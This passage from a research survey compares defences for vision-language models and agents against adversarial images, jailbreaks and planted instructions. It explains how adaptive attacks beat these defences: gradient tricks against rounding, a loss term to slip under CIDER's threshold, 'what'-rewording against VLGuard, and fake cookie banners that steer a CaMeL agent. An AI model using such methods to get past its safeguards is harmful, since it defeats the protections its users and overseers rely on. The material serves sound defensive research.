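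Two of the 12 change the prompt to protect agents from planted instructions. Spotlighting puts delimiters around untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for agents with tools, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search aimed at the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

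### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a common reason why defences for image classifiers looked stronger than they were. The defences produced obfuscated gradients, which give the attacker's search no useful direction even though adversarial images still exist.

A defence can round pixel values to whole steps, so that 120.3 and 120.4 both become 120. A tiny change then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. An attacker can get around this by applying the rounding when running the model but ignoring it when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

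Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more effectively than people do, while people still outperform algorithms at attacking language models. An attacker can therefore search for effective image perturbations automatically and with little compute, and a test that omits such a search is weak evidence of how a defence performs in the worst case.

### Changing the image before the model reads it

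Bailey and colleagues tested two simple defences against images that force LLaVA to output a fixed sentence. They added random noise to the pixels or compressed the image as a JPEG, at various strengths. Images made with a larger perturbation budget withstood more noise. The movable patches survived heavy noise and heavy compression, probably because they contained recognisable objects and text. The researchers had not optimised any of the images to survive these defences, so an adaptive attack would probably do better.

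Purification uses a generative model to remove the perturbation. A diffusion model, for example, learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, so it can replace a perturbed photograph with a similar one that lacks the perturbation. *CoDefend* (2025), which proposes such a method, argues that purification takes little compute and works with any vision-language model without retraining it.

The most relevant test of purification is an attack that computes gradients through the purifier itself. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody had tried this on the diffusion purifiers it covers. Even a perfect purifier would leave readable instructions in place.

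### Detecting adversarial images

A detector can reject a suspicious image instead of repairing it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, noticed that images optimised for jailbreaks had vectors closer to harmful requests than ordinary photographs did. Denoising the images reduced this similarity. Their detector, CIDER, therefore flags an image if

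cos(request, image) − cos(request, denoised image) > τ

where τ is a threshold. If the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.22 and τ is 0.05, CIDER flags the image and refuses the request.

The detector CIDER caught about 80% of 800 pairs of harmful requests and adversarial images. It reduced the jailbreak success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4, and added about one second of computation per query. An older detector, JailGuard, compares the answers a model gives to several altered copies of the input, which took about eight times as long as answering normally.

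The main drawback is a drop of about 30% in performance on ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the outright refusals, but the way they set the threshold may also contribute. They chose it so that 95% of unaltered pictures would pass, but paired those pictures with unrelated harmful requests. Ordinary questions are usually about the picture, so denoising may reduce the similarity even without a perturbation.

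Passing the denoised image to the model instead of refusing hardly changed ordinary performance, but it removed much of the protection. Denoising alone was therefore a weak defence against these jailbreaks.

The CIDER paper does not report an attack designed to evade the detector. Such an attack could add a loss term that keeps the change in similarity below the threshold. Detectors that refuse flagged inputs also make forced refusals easier, because a third party only has to plant an image that the detector flags.

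Other detectors look for planted instructions. Jain and colleagues describe a two-stage check that first tests whether an image is the kind the application expects, then looks for malicious instructions in it. They also cite evidence that attackers can evade language-model detectors by rewording instructions or spreading them over several steps.

### Training the model to refuse

VLGuard is a collection of pictures and questions for teaching vision-language models to refuse harmful requests. A version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on it complied with almost none of VLGuard's harmful requests. But Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that the model had partly learned to react to the opening word of a request. More than 80% of the harmless questions in the training data began with "what", while "share" appeared only in harmful requests.

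Rewording a harmful request to begin with "what" raised the attack success rate to 29% with one attempt and above 50% with three or more. Other rewordings did not work. The model also often refused harmless questions that began with "share". The training had taught the model to refuse without teaching it to recognise harm reliably.

Chen, Yao and colleagues instead used machine unlearning, which reduces the influence of harmful answers on the model without teaching it a standard refusal. They report that this lowered attack success by up to 60% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84%. They tested it on harmful requests and drawn text, but not on optimised perturbations.

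Adversarial training targets perturbations directly. Extending it from LLaVA's encoder to the projector and decoder made the model more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. The training takes a lot of compute because developers have to search for new perturbations throughout. Progress on image classifiers has also been slow. Bailey and colleagues note that the best accuracy on a standard set of small pictures, under attack at 8/255, rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

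### Correcting activations during the answer

The corrections for visible jailbreaks reverse a shift that pictures cause in the decoder. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, tested a related method, ASTRA, on optimised images. They made 16 adversarial images and masked random groups of visual tokens to find which tokens contributed most to an agreeing answer. They then averaged the difference in the decoder's activations with and without those tokens to get a harmful direction, v.

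As the model writes, ASTRA changes the activation h for each new token to

h* = h − α × max(0, cos(h − h₀, v) × ‖h‖) × v / ‖v‖

where h₀ is the average activation over many inputs and α sets the strength. Suppose v is (1, 0), h₀ is (5, 2) and α is 0.5. An activation of (8, 6) differs from the average by (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v. The length of h is 10, so ASTRA subtracts 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 from the first entry and leaves (5, 6). An activation of (3, 4) lies on the other side of the average, so it stays the same. This condition is meant to protect ordinary answers.

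The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeed with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The protective prompt reminds the model to behave responsibly. ECSO checks the model's answer and, if it seems unsafe, replaces the picture with text.

| Defence | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, no defence | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| None | 44.6 | 67.3 |
| Protective prompt | 35.5 | 50.0 |
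| ECSO | 40.9 | 30.0 |
| JailGuard | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| Correction learned from text refusals | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| ASTRA | 9.1 | 6.1 |

On MiniGPT-4, ASTRA brought compliance below the rate for unaltered images, so it must do more than undo the perturbation. However, the test favoured ASTRA, because the images used to build it had the same perturbation budget as the attack images. Wang, Wang and Zhang report that ASTRA also works against drawn text, text-only jailbreaks and adaptive attacks.

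The correction learned from text refusals more than halved the success of hidden perturbations on both models, which suggests that these attacks interfere with the same refusal mechanism that handles typed requests. But a correction learned from text jailbreaks had no effect on Qwen2-VL, so the result depends on how the correction is learned.

### Prompts and output filters

A protective prompt requires the fewest resources of any defence, since it needs no training and hardly any computation. In tests by Jin and colleagues, AdaShield's prompt considerably reduced FigStep's success. The prompt in the table above did much less against perturbed images. Apparently, an image that makes the model very likely to begin its reply by agreeing can override a written reminder.

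Developers can also use an algorithm to find a better protective prompt. Nasr and colleagues attacked one such defence for language models, RPO, and succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases. The same kinds of attack worked with and without the protective prompts they tested.

An output filter checks the finished answer for harmful content. It does not have to read the image, so the perturbation has no direct effect on it. But the filter can only catch outputs that look harmful. A filter for dangerous instructions would probably let through a wrong description of a street, a link to an attacker's website or an email that contains the user's own words.

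### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers can limit what a hijacking image can make an agent do, instead of making the model resist the image. In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, a planner receives only the user's request and writes the agent's program before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, with a modest drop in completed tasks.

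CaMeL can also prevent data theft. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL labels data from untrusted sources and applies policies about which information may go into which tool calls. A policy could, for example, stop the agent from sending a private file to an address it found on a web page.

Agents that work from screenshots are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for many situations. A separate vision-language model reads the screen and answers the program's questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible or where a button is. Text or pixels on the screen can influence these answers but cannot add new actions to the program.

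This protection reduces what the agent can do. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected agent completed 28% with one attempt at each and 57% with five. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

An attacker can still choose among the actions in the program. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, so the agent's routine step of closing such banners took it to the attacker's website. In another attack, a perturbed advertisement made the vision-language model return the wrong place to click. This attack also got past a check by other models, even when the check was strict enough that it often rejected harmless screens.

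The planner therefore stops arbitrary planted commands, but false descriptions can still steer the agent. Information-flow policies help little here, because the same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

### Randomised smoothing

All of these defences except the planner's restriction on new actions rely on tests, which a better attack could overturn. Randomised smoothing, the technique behind certified radii, instead offers a mathematical guarantee. The defender runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common output. With two possible outputs, the formula for the certified radius simplifies to

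R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability of the more common output and σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. No perturbation with a length below R can change the winner. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy images only slightly, so the proportions of the outputs cannot change much.

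Early work on vision-language models, such as *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023), used randomized smoothing to certify a single class prediction. A long answer is harder to certify because the same content can be worded in many ways. Ten noisy copies of a photograph might produce ten correct descriptions in different words. If each wording counts as a separate output, none has a majority, so no output can be certified.

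In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of possible outputs by having a second model label each answer harmful or harmless. They also proposed grouping answers by meaning, or certifying robots that choose from a short list of commands. They tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA-1.6 with σ = 0.5. Certifying an answer with 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, while 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds. The certified radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000.

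The guarantee covers much smaller changes than most attacks make. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and at the confidence level used, 10,000 harmless answers out of 10,000 would guarantee safety only against changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.6. Changing every value in a 336 × 336 image by 4/255 produces a change of length 9.1.

The proof also assumes that the second model, the judge, mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. Suppose 70% of the answers are harmful, and the judge mistakes 40% of those for harmless but labels the rest correctly. It would label 58% of all answers harmless, so the system would certify the wrong result. The small judges that Gao tested also missed many harmful answers but rarely flagged harmless ones.

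An answer certified as harmless can still be false, so an image could still force a model to give a false description. Jain and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult to certify a model's whole process of generating answers and following instructions.

### Does any defence cover all four main failures?

The table summarises the evidence on jailbreaks, hijacking, false descriptions and privacy leakage. A dash means no known test, and "mixed" means the defence worked in some tests but failed or did little in others.

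| Defence | Jailbreak | Hijacking | False description | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and JPEG compression | – | Failed on movable patches | – | – |
| Denoising alone | Mostly failed | – | – | – |
| CIDER | Worked on perturbed images | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard | Mixed: failed after rewording | – | – | – |
| Robust encoder | Worked in a small test | Worked at 4/255 | Worked in part | – |
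| ASTRA | Worked | – | – | – |
| Protective prompts | Mixed: better on drawn text | Failed on adaptive text attacks | Helped with unperturbed images | – |
| ECSO | Mixed | – | – | – |
| Planner that cannot see the screen | Not designed for this | Mixed: stopped new actions only | Failed | – |
| Randomised smoothing | Guaranteed for very small changes | – | – | – |

No defence is known to have worked against all four failures. A robust encoder comes closest, with at least partial success against three. It would probably also hinder theft of the user's text by perturbed images, but not by readable instructions.

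Many of the other defences look for signs of one particular failure, so they are unlikely to work for every failure. CIDER compares the image with a harmful request, and VLGuard trains the model to refuse. But an image can make the model recommend a website without a harmful request or a question the model should refuse. A defence's success against jailbreaks alone is therefore weak evidence about whether the failures share a cause.

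Researchers could fill many of the gaps with existing attacks. Bailey and colleagues made images for each of the four failures on the same LLaVA model, so those images could test every defence that works with that model. Researchers would then have to search for new images for each failure with the defence in place, because the original images would show only whether it stops attacks that weren't designed to get past it.
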